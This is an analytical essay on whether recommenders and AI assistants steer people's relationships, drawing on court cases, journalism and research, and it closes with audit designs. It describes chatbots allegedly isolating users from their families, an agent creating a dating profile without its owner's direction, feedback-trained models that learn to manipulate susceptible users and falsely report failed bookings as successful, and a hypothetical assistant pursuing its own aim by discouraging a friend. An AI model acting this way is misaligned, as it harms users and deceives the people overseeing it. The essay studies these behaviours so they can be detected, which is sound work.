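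An auditor can test a personal agent with an invented owner, contacts and messages, and record whom the agent approaches. This keeps real correspondence out of the audit, but an agent may behave differently with 20 fictional contacts than with a decade of someone's email. To study how agents behave with real email, auditors would need the company's logs, which contain messages from people who may not know that an agent has read them. A secure facility where researchers can run approved analyses without taking copies away would protect those people better than handing over the data.

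## Cases recorded by journalists, courts and users

Most known cases came to light outside audits, when someone saw an odd name on a screen, read a relative's conversations with a chatbot, or forced a company to hand over documents in court. These cases can establish that something happened and how people found out, but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the suggestions and conversations that cause no trouble. They also rarely reveal why a system acted as it did. In each case, the first explanation worth testing is the ordinary one, that the system was optimizing for engagement or growth and had no aim concerning the relationship itself.

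### The psychiatrist's patients

In the summer of 2015, Facebook began suggesting a psychiatrist's patients to her as friends. A week later, one of her patients, a snowboarder in his thirties, showed her his suggestions. Facebook usually suggested people of his age who shared his hobbies, but now the list included a man of 70 with a walker and someone with cerebral palsy. He guessed that they were her patients too. She recognised some of her patients on the list, but confirming his guess would have breached their privacy. Another patient learned the full name of someone she had seen in the office lift when Facebook suggested that person to her.

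Splinter's *Facebook recommended that this psychiatrist's patients friend each other* (2016), by the journalist Kashmir Hill, calls the psychiatrist Lisa. Her patients included people with HIV and people who had attempted suicide. She had not befriended any of them on Facebook, looked up their profiles or shared her contacts. She suspected that Facebook had noticed them all in the same building, but the company said it had used location for friend suggestions only in a brief test, and only at the level of cities. Lisa later found that she had given Facebook her mobile number. Hill guessed that the patients had this number in their phones and had let Facebook read their contacts.

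If Hill was right, this was friend-of-friend recommendation on a network that none of the patients could see. Suppose 50 patients have Lisa's number and all of them upload their contacts. Software that treats a stored number as a connection would find that all 1,225 pairs of patients share a contact. It needs no information about anyone's health, and it would treat a plumber's customers the same way. Weaver argued in *Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps* (2016) that people could also deliberately exploit such suggestions to find out sensitive information.

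The guess fits the snowboarder's list well, but nobody confirmed it. Hill could not ask the patients what they had uploaded, because Lisa could not put them in touch. A Facebook spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that the phone number was the link (Fortune, 2016), and said the company could not explain a particular suggestion without more information from the people involved. There is no record that any of the patients became friends. The suggestions caused harm by revealing a connection, so counting new friendships would not have detected that harm.

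Hill reported a similar problem in 2017, in Gizmodo's *How Facebook Outs Sex Workers*. A Californian, called Leila in the article, kept her sex work off Facebook and used a separate name, email address and phone number for it. Facebook still suggested some of her regular clients to her on her real-name account, and may have suggested her to them. Members of support groups for sex workers told her it had happened to them too.

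The phone-number explanation is less convincing here because Leila used separate numbers, although one slip by her or a client could have been enough. She suspected location data or information from other apps, but Facebook denied using either. It said the suggestions drew on more than 100 signals but did not identify the one responsible. Facebook also told Hill about a setting that would remove a user from other people's suggestions. The day after publication it withdrew the claim because most users did not have the setting and it did not work for those who did. Facebook later said of such cases, "We fell short here, and we will do better."

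Ela Darling, a pornography performer, had a second, private account for keeping up with people she knew in ordinary life. Facebook's algorithm for adding friendships suggested it to her fans. Some of them harassed her and tried to track down her family, and she deleted the account. The pursuit of growth is enough to explain these suggestions, because software optimized to propose people who know each other does not exclude those who would rather hide the connection.

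### Children's accounts suggested to suspicious adults

The evidence about Instagram is much stronger because it includes measurements by the app's owner, now called Meta. In June 2019, company executives shared figures on the accounts Instagram suggested to "groomers", their term for users they had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (Griffin and Wagner, 2025) reports that 27 per cent of these suggested accounts belonged to minors, compared with 7 per cent of the accounts suggested to all adults. The US Federal Trade Commission presented the figures in federal court in May 2025.

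The rate for groomers was 3.9 times the rate for others (27 divided by 7), and Norring (2026) likewise put it at "nearly four times" in testimony to the US Senate. If the software had ignored how people behaved, both groups would have received about the same share. The difference shows that it responded to something about these users, most likely the accounts they already followed or viewed. Meta's staff tested this in June 2019 and found that people who followed minors' accounts received suggestions of similar accounts.

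One would expect this from a recommender that offers people more of what they already engage with. Meta had probably identified many of the groomers through their contact with children, and the recommender would have drawn on the same history. The figures are therefore no evidence that the software had any aim concerning children. But they do show that Meta had a list of suspicious accounts and could have stopped suggesting children to them.

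In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms recommend vulnerable children's accounts to sexual predators, and predators' accounts to children, when the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls.

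It is harder to say how many ties resulted. The judge cites an internal chat from October 2020 in which a Meta employee wrote that People You May Know was responsible for 80 per cent of "violating adult/minor connections". beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram’s algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment* relays a figure of 75 per cent from another employee, and says a colleague asked why the company had not switched the feature off between adults and children. Neither employee's remark includes a method of counting. The percentages are probably the shares of these connections attributed to the feature, and some of the adults might have found the same children by searching or reading comments.

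After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* quotes a court filing in which plaintiffs say that Instagram recommended nearly 2 million minors to adult groomers in three months, and that 22 per cent of the recommendations led to a follow request. If each minor was recommended at least once, there were more than 400,000 requests. It is unclear from the filing how many of the children accepted. After Babel dates the 2 million figure to 2023, but Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) dates it to 2019. The filing also describes a 2022 internal audit, which found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially dangerous adults to teenagers in a single day. That count could include many harmless people if the audit defined suspicious behaviour broadly.

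### What the New Mexico courts decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. A month later, newly unredacted passages of the complaint revealed that staff had known in 2020 and 2021 that People You May Know was connecting adults with children, according to Fortune (2024). *Children targeted with sexually explicit photos on Facebook and Instagram, lawsuit claims* (Duffy) reports that the passages also described a 2020 warning from an Apple executive, who told Meta that someone had solicited the executive's 12-year-old on Facebook. The incident shows that parents had noticed the danger, but it does not establish that a recommendation led the adult to the child.

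In the first part of the case, in March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of 5,000 dollars for each, or 375 million dollars in total. The jury was deciding whether Meta had misled young users about the risks of its platforms, not how its recommender worked. In the second part, on August 6, Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another 567 million dollars. Much of his ruling concerns depression, sleep and compulsive use, so the combined 942 million dollars does not measure the harm done by suggesting children's accounts.

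Biedscheid also ordered Meta not to recommend under-18s in New Mexico to adults they are not connected with, according to Tech Policy Press. The order resembles the British rule on suggesting children's accounts, but it applies only to Meta and only in New Mexico. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the court-ordered reforms will last five years.

After the ruling, Meta said that it works hard to keep people safe and would defend itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts", according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta also said it would appeal. A judgment of 25 billion dollars against Meta in October, described in Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026), came in a different New Mexico case, about what the company told consumers about privacy.

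### Supporters of Islamic State

In 2018, two researchers at the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit campaign group, studied about 1,000 Facebook users in 96 countries who supported Islamic State. They concluded that Facebook's friend suggestions "routinely introduced" these supporters to one another, according to The Telegraph's *Facebook accused of introducing extremists to one another through 'suggested friends' feature*.

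Gizmodo Australia reports that when the researchers, Gregory Waters and Robert Postings, interacted with extremists on Facebook, or merely researched them, the site recommended more and more extremists. Their accounts worked rather like the artificial ones in a sock-puppet audit, but there was no comparison account that looked at something else. The observation supports the ordinary explanation, because Waters and Postings had no sympathy with Islamic State and the software still suggested its supporters as friends, based on whom the two had looked at. Postings said that Facebook, in its desire to connect as many people as possible, had "inadvertently created a system" that connects extremists, the New York Post reported in *Facebook's 'suggested friends' feature is boon to terrorists*.

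No one knows how many ties the suggestions caused. The Telegraph wrote that Facebook had helped to introduce thousands of extremists, but the researchers could not see the supporters' suggestion lists or what they had clicked. Supporters also had other ways to meet. Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Blocks Measures Aimed At Curbing Presence Of Extremist Groups* says that a group of American supporters held weekly meetings on Facebook Live, where they could have found each other without a suggestion. But two people in distant countries with no language or acquaintance in common have few other ways to become friends, so for some pairs the suggestion may have been decisive.

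### Chatbots and families

Plaintiffs in chatbot lawsuits allege that the software weakened users' existing relationships. Zane Shamblin, a graduate student in Texas, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in October 2023, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms representing his parents. He died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. His parents sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on November 6, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself from human contact and that the isolation contributed to his mental illness, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

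Matthew and Maria Raine had made a similar allegation in August 2025, in the first such suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated their 16-year-old son, Adam, from his loved ones when he talked about his mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A third suit concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne, and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. The plaintiffs claim that months of conversation with ChatGPT turned him against her. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) quote the plaintiffs as saying that she "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she could not see.

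These claims remain allegations. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, the Shamblin suit is now in a coordinated proceeding in California state court, and a related suit joined other cases in San Francisco Superior Court on February 3, 2026, under the number 5431. Collins and colleagues also report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had temporarily restricted some of ChatGPT's behaviour out of caution about mental health, and suggested that it had since fixed the problems. His remark did not answer the claim that ChatGPT had come between a mother and son.

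These cases are unusual because there are chat logs. Hill had to guess what data lay behind a friend suggestion, but the Shamblins' lawyers can quote months of what ChatGPT wrote to their son. IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* reports that his mother learned from the conversation on his laptop how he had spent his last four hours. The logs are good evidence of the chatbot's attempted influence, though lawyers quote the passages that help their clients.

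They are weaker evidence of what the conversations caused. People who are becoming seriously ill often withdraw from their families, and that withdrawal may be why they turn to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, but their experiment was far too small to detect a severe effect on one user in 100,000, so it doesn't contradict the families. A few lawsuits can't show that such an effect exists either, given how many people use ChatGPT.

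The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed the model to mirror users' emotions, respond with affection and follow up in ways that prolonged the conversation. Such a model would agree with a user who complained about his parents, even if it had no aim concerning them. The full logs could be used to test this explanation. If ChatGPT criticised only the relatives whom the user had criticised first, agreeableness would be enough to explain it. If it discouraged contact with people the user had described warmly, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps that seeing family reduces the time users spend with the chatbot.

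A teacher told Rolling Stone that her partner of seven years first used ChatGPT to plan his days and became captivated by it within four or five weeks. "He would listen to the bot over me," she said, in a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). She could see the change as it happened, but her account gives only one side of a troubled relationship and comes without a chat log.

### Communities around AI personas

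Chatbots may also give strangers a reason to meet. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other websites for people who had formed intense attachments to a persona their chatbot had taken on. Many of them shared similar symbols and spiritual language, and Lopez named the phenomenon Spiralism. Gizmodo, citing Rolling Stone, describes its followers as people gathered on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

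The new ties here are between users, and no one has produced evidence that a chatbot introduced one user to another. The chatbots seem to have contributed a shared vocabulary. If one model gives thousands of people the same spirals and glyphs, they will recognise each other's posts, much as the label "same hometown" gave strangers on Sun and Taylor's network a reason to connect. But users could also have picked up the symbols from each other after they met, then typed them into their own chatbots. Reddit's ordinary tools for finding communities may have done more to bring them together than any persona. Lopez also searched specifically for affected accounts, so the search doesn't measure what share of chatbot users were affected.

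A support group for people harmed by chatbots formed on the same two platforms as the Spiralists, Reddit and Discord, but through one man's messages. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, had a relative who spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson told Michigan Public (2026) that he searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations. The group moved to Discord after its Reddit chat grew unwieldy. The existence of a community about chatbots is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot assembled it. The six cases among about ten replies also don't show how common such harm is, because Brisson wrote only to people who had already described something going wrong.

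### A dating profile that nobody requested

In February 2026, Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that an AI agent had begun looking for a partner for its owner without his direction. Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, had signed up for OpenClaw as a general assistant. The agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for dates on people's behalf. "Yes, I am looking for love," he said, but the profile did not show who he really was, according to *Hot bots* (2026), the story as carried by The Star. AFP also found a profile on the site that used a model's photographs without her consent.

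The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the case as *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it does not independently confirm what happened. There is no report that Luo met anyone, and no published log of the instructions he gave the agent.

Engagement explains this case less well than the others, because the agent had no feed to keep Luo on. More plausibly, the agent did more than he intended. OpenClaw works through add-on packages called skills, and the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, notes that some of these automate dating. An agent with broad permission to be useful, information that its owner was single and access to a dating skill could create a profile as a routine task, like booking a dental appointment. Even so, software would have started a search for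 a partner on its own initiative. Checking whether this happened would require reading Luo's instructions and the agent's record of its steps.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Time until it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist's patients | The psychiatrist and a patient | Suggestions on their screens | About a year |
| Children on Instagram | Meta's staff | Internal measurements | Nearly six years for the 2019 figures |
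| Zane Shamblin | His family, after his death | Saved conversations | About four months after he died |
| Luo's dating profile | Luo | The profile itself | Three months at most after OpenClaw's release |

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the psychiatrist's case to July 2015 in its entry *Facebook People You May Know*. Hill published in August 2016, so the first figure is fairly reliable. The figure for Luo is only an upper limit, based on OpenClaw's appearance in November 2025.

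Users quickly noticed suggestions that looked wrong to them. The snowboarder spotted the older patients because they were so unlike his usual suggestions. If Lisa's patients had all been snowboarders in their thirties, Facebook could have revealed them to each other without anyone remarking on it. Case reports therefore over-represent influence that is conspicuous, embarrassing or tragic. Nobody in these cases complained about a person the software had left out.

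The influence on Instagram was large enough to measure, yet it took the longest to become public. When Instagram suggested a child's account to an adult, the adult had no reason to report it and the child could not see that Instagram had made the suggestion. Only Meta could compare the 27 and 7 per cent figures, and outsiders saw the comparison only after a regulator presented it in court.

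## What it would mean for a system to steer ties for its own ends

The pursuit of engagement or growth can explain most of the recorded cases. But a skewed pattern of ties can have other causes, and an outsider who sees only the pattern can't tell which one produced it. People may have chosen the ties themselves. The pattern may be a side effect of the objective engineers trained the system on. The operator, the company that runs the system, may have given an instruction that produces it. Or the system may have an aim that neither its users nor its operator set.

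An aim here is a tendency to bring about some outcome in many situations, by whatever means are available, even when training doesn't reward it and nobody has asked for it. A system could have such an aim without being conscious. Its influence on ties would count as steering only if it came from an operator's instruction or the system's own aim. Side effects would not count, because they are not directed at any particular pattern of ties.

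### One assistant and one lapsed friendship

Suppose Ana uses an AI assistant every day, and her friend Dev distrusts AI. Over a year they stop seeing each other. Researchers then find that, among thousands of users, friendships with people who distrust AI end more often than other friendships.

Ana may have tired of Dev's lectures. Or the friendship may already have been fading, and she began confiding in the assistant because she was lonely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that observational studies of AI companions can't rule this out.

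The drift could also be a side effect of training. If engineers trained the assistant to earn good ratings, it may have learned to agree with users' complaints. When Dev mocks Ana for using it, she complains about him and it takes her side. Friends who like AI give her less to complain about. Training that relies on users' ratings does reward such agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one's, although the sycophantic answers left them less willing to repair their conflicts. Those answers were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

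A chatbot that agrees with its user could weaken a friendship without criticizing the friend. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then asked about a future conversation with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (by 0.26). But this would affect all of Ana's friendships, not only the one with Dev. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, so it is uncertain how far agreement turns users against particular friends.

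An operator could produce the same pattern through the assistant's standing instructions, for example by telling it to reassure users whose friends criticise the product. The operator's only motive might be to keep subscribers.

Finally, the assistant might have an aim of its own, such as keeping its influence over Ana. Dev keeps urging her to stop using the assistant, so it drafts distant replies to his messages and suggests other plans for the evenings when he is free.

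The explanations make different predictions about what happens when something changes:

| Explanation | Engineers retrain the assistant so that agreement earns nothing | The operator withdraws any instruction about critics | Ana stops minding Dev's views on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own choices | Little change | Little change | She sees more of Dev |
| Side effect of the objective | The assistant agrees less and the drift shrinks | Little change | She complains less, so the drift shrinks |
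| Operator's instruction | Little change, if the assistant still follows instructions | The assistant stops discouraging contact | The assistant still discourages contact, probably with less success |
| Aim of the system | The drift may continue, unless retraining happens to remove the aim | The drift continues | The assistant still discourages contact, perhaps in new ways |

Real cases could combine several of these causes. An aim is also hard to establish because it mainly predicts that the behaviour will persist, and behaviour can persist for more ordinary reasons, for example if retraining fails to remove an old habit. Ana and Dev may also stay apart after the cause has gone, much as follows on X seem to outlast the feed that prompted them, so what the assistant writes about Dev is better evidence than whether the friendship recovers.

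### How training can reward changing people

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score in two ways. It can make better predictions, or it can make its user base easier to predict by changing users or driving some of them away. For a system that recommends people, a member who knows only nurses and accepts only suggestions to connect with nurses is very easy to predict.

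The same problem arises if the score is a measure of activity. Suppose a dating app shows Ana one person a day, and engineers reward its software for the number of messages she sends. These figures are invented:

| Suggestion today | Messages today | Messages tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good match | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Worse match | 6 | 9 | 15 |

After a good match, Ana arranges to meet the man and hardly opens the app the next day. After a worse one, she is still looking. Software that counts only today's messages suggests the good match, while software that counts both days equally suggests the worse one. If tomorrow's messages have weight w, the worse match wins when

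6 + 9w > 10 + 2w

which means that w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The software needs no concept of loneliness to learn this. It only has to find that certain suggestions tend to come before busy days.

Krueger and colleagues showed that rewarding only today's result, an obvious remedy, can fail. They wrote a simple game where a program chooses each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round's reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training methods it almost never did.

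The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the current one, so selection favoured them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a program behaves as though it did not exist, and they concluded that the added selection had revealed such an incentive.

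A company could do the same thing by accident. If it tests ten short-sighted recommenders and keeps whichever has the most active users after three months, it selects for any that make users more active by changing them, even if none of the ten plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and by more. They had built some of this drift into the simulation, where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. The result therefore shows that a training method can amplify such drift, not that the drift occurs in real life. They tried to prevent this effect by moving programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

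In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy with the available content. To measure the harm to users, the researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement, and scored both by users' preferences at the time and by their initial preferences.

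| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run recommender got more engagement by shifting users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations were worthless. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced engagement. The researchers chose a setting in which changing people would increase engagement, and the software recommended content, not people, so the results don't show how often this happens on real platforms.

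It is also hard to say which of a person's preferences a system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. Leaving him alone scores zero. Over two steps the choices score the same, and over three or more, converting him scores higher. Bob would then approve of what the system had done. Similarly, if an assistant helped to end Ana's friendship with Dev, she might sincerely report that she was better off, so a satisfaction survey would not settle whether the assistant had served her.

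Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which preferences count. Each could either reward undesirable influence or make a system so cautious that it might do nothing useful. Shortening the period over which a system collects rewards rules out slow manipulation but still allows clickbait, which brings immediate reward but reduces trust later.

Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that chatbot training has mostly erred towards the short term. They say ratings of single conversations capture comfort and convenience but miss gradual harm to people's relationships, and they want developers to train for long-term well-being. But a company might measure long-term use instead, because it is easier to count. If Carroll and colleagues are right, training over a longer period would then increase the system's reward for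 changing people.

Training creates all of these incentives, so they support the side-effect explanation. A system could isolate Ana in this way without any aim beyond what its training rewarded.

### Why ties might be useful to a system with its own aims

The argument that such a system would steer ties has five premises:

1. The system has lasting aims that neither its users nor its operator set.
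2. People can help or hinder those aims, for example by giving the system access to their accounts or by switching it off.
3. Relationships carry information and trust and allow people to organise, so influence over relationships brings influence over all three.
4. People with fewer human contacts are less open to correction by others.
5. The system can change people's ties and predict the results well enough to benefit.

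If all five are true, the system has a reason to steer ties even if it has no interest in friendship as such.

Many critics would reject the premise that these systems have lasting aims. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and on the conversation so far. A chatbot that criticises a user's friend in one conversation may recommend calling the same friend in the next, in which case it has no lasting aim for the ties to serve. This objection is strongest for chatbots that start each conversation afresh. It is weaker for personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots, which remember their owners and keep working between conversations, although memory alone does not give a system aims.

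A related objection is that operators are the more immediate concern. Companies certainly have lasting aims, including growth and revenue, and they control the assistant's training and instructions. A perfectly obedient assistant could separate Ana from Dev if its operator wanted that. This is a good reason to examine operators first, but it doesn't show that a system could never have aims of its own. If an assistant's own aim coincided with its operator's, for example by helping to keep subscribers, the operator would have little reason to look for it.

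*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to switch off a dangerous AI because they feel for it. It cites an experiment in which participants more often left a small robot running if it had fearfully objected to being switched off. But this problem depends on a bond between a person and a machine, which a system could encourage without affecting anyone's friendships. Ana can also cancel her subscription to a commercial model, but only the company's staff can shut the model down.

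Good evidence supports the general claim that relationships carry information and trust. Knox and colleagues quote the sociologist Nicholas Christakis, who says that people we never meet influence us through our friends and family. A system that affected who talks to whom could therefore affect what many people hear. But steering ties may be a poor way to get these benefits. An assistant with access to Ana's email already has much of the information her friends could provide, and it can write to people directly.

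Isolation might remove a source of correction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives can limit the effects of a sycophantic chatbot by offering the honest pushback it does not. However, the number of contacts matters less than what they believe. Someone with fifty friends in a community devoted to an AI persona may hear less disagreement than someone with one blunt sister. Sudden withdrawal may also alarm relatives, who then look at the chat logs.

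The premises about influence and isolation also support opposite predictions, because an isolated user is easier to keep but a popular one can spread information and recruit others. The argument therefore doesn't predict that a system with its own aims would make people lonelier. A more careful version would predict that users lose contacts who object to the system and gain others who don't. The drift away from Dev fits that prediction, but an assistant that merely agrees with complaints could also produce it.

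The remaining premise is that a system could do all this. The laboratory planner learned to rearrange groups, but only with millions of practice rounds and complete records. Friendships change over months, for reasons a system often can't observe. An assistant would struggle to learn by trial and error which remark had ended a friendship, although it might already know a good deal about how friendships end from the stories and advice columns in its training data.

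### What current models do

Most of the relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 examined what a model writes to one user, and none showed a model steering ties between people for its own ends.

The clearest demonstration that feedback can teach manipulation is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a model acted as a therapist, and some users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. An average over all users could also miss an assistant that discouraged friendships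 for only a few susceptible users.

Attempts to fix the behaviour sometimes made it subtler. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write replies that users would mark with a heart, a reaction that about one message in a thousand received. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. In a live test, a moderate version of the model raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a more aggressive one by 28 per cent. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began ending its replies with lines such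 as "Bye! Sending Love!", which is a crude way to win approval, not evidence of a hidden plan. The researchers did not measure whether users' friendships changed.

Instructions can also make a model manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. The model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3 per cent of its replies about policy when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, so counting manipulative cues is a poor measure of influence. The researchers, acting as an operator, set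 the goals, which concerned policy, investments and health supplements, not whom anyone should befriend.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on messages based on real conversations. When users were distressed or having trouble with a relationship, the models presented themselves as a source of comfort or a replacement for human connection in 63 per cent of the checks for this behaviour. The researchers selected or rewrote messages to which older models had responded badly, so this figure is not the rate in ordinary use. The category is also broad enough to include well-meant offers of comfort.

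Across all types of problem behaviour, xAI's Grok models went from failing 67.3 per cent of checks to failing 13.8 per cent in 19 months. A change this large suggests that the behaviour depends on how companies train their models. Huang and colleagues scored only the replies and did not track whether users saw less of other people.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions reported that some companions claimed to be the only ones who truly understood them, and said that friends or family would not understand or did not deserve their confidences. Such remarks could weaken users' ties with their friends or family. But the study relies on users' accounts, which can't show whether the remarks came from training, the company's instructions or a character the user chose. For example, Knox and colleagues note that Character.AI offers a character called "possessive boyfriend".

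In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was really in love with it. The chatbot was plainly trying to turn him against his wife, and it is hard to see why Microsoft would have wanted that. But the outburst need not reflect a lasting aim, since Knox and colleagues suggest that models can pick up jealous behaviour from online posts and fiction in their training data. A lasting aim would be a better explanation if the chatbot had worked against the marriage in separate conversations and tried a new approach when one failed.

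Williams and colleagues had one of their models write out its reasoning before replying to users, to find out why their models behaved as they did. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, often while showing a willingness to manipulate them. In rare cases it gave an openly harmful motive. If the written reasoning is accurate, this behaviour resembles an intention to manipulate. But such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

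Some of the harmful habits also carried over to settings where Williams and colleagues had not trained the models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a similar result by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained on narrow, unsafe tasks began to behave harmfully or deceptively outside them. A system with its own aims would have to generalise in this way, but so would one with only bad habits. In neither experiment did the researchers ask a model to influence whom a person knows.

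## Tests that could reveal steering

A social network whose owner also sells an AI assistant might never suggest Dev, who distrusts AI, as a friend to Ana. That one omission wouldn't prove steering. But if the software regularly leaves out people who distrust AI, records and experiments could show the pattern, and further tests could narrow down the reason.

The table lists six kinds of test. Its last column shows where companies or researchers have used each one, and which are still proposals for people recommenders.

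| Test | Data needed | What it can detect | How it can fail | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting holdout group | Members who never receive suggestions, and everyone's ties | How many ties suggestions cause, and between whom | Held-out members' friends still receive suggestions | Twitter's home feed. A proposal for people recommenders |
| Logs of all candidates | Everyone the software considered, with scores | The step at which someone dropped out | Gaps in the log, or several sources with the same effect | LinkedIn computes unseen rankings of possible contacts to test features. A proposal as a check for steering |
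| Random suggestions | A small share of places filled by chance | Whether members' own preferences explain a skew | Too few acceptances | Videos on Kuaishou. A proposal for people recommenders |
| Paired requests | Two requests that differ in one trait | Whether the trait changes the suggestion | The cue conveys more than the trait | Language models that recommend doctors. A proposal for friend suggestions |
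| Comparison with the stated objective | Scores, results and a statement of the objective | A skew that the objective doesn't explain | The comparison lacks a legitimate input | LinkedIn's recommenders, to check for gender bias |
| Tracking of the whole network | Dated ties over several years | Slow changes in who connects with whom | No second network for comparison | Launches of recommenders on Facebook and Twitter. A proposal as a continuous check |

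### Why suggestions are cheaper to check than friendships

Most suggestions don't lead to friendships. Among strangers in Sun and Taylor's experiment, fewer than 0.1 per cent of displayed pairs became friends, so a test that counts friendships needs a very large sample.

Suppose 0.1 per cent of displayed pairs become friends under one version of the software and 0.105 per cent under another, a relative increase of 5 per cent. The auditor observes n pairs under each version. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the observed difference varies by chance around the true one, with a standard error of

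SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

At the usual 5 per cent level, the auditor reports an effect only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If there were no effect, that would happen one time in twenty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

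n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With these rates, the auditor needs about 6.4 million pairs for each version. Detecting a relative increase of 10 per cent takes about 1.6 million, because doubling the effect cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter. A higher base rate also reduces the sample. If 0.5 per cent of pairs become friends, which is close to the rate for people with mutual friends in the same experiment, detecting the 5 per cent increase takes about 1.3 million pairs.

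Checking the suggestions themselves takes far less data. Suppose people who like AI make up half of the candidates but receive 51 per cent of suggestions. The auditor knows the expected share, so only one sample varies by chance, and the formula becomes

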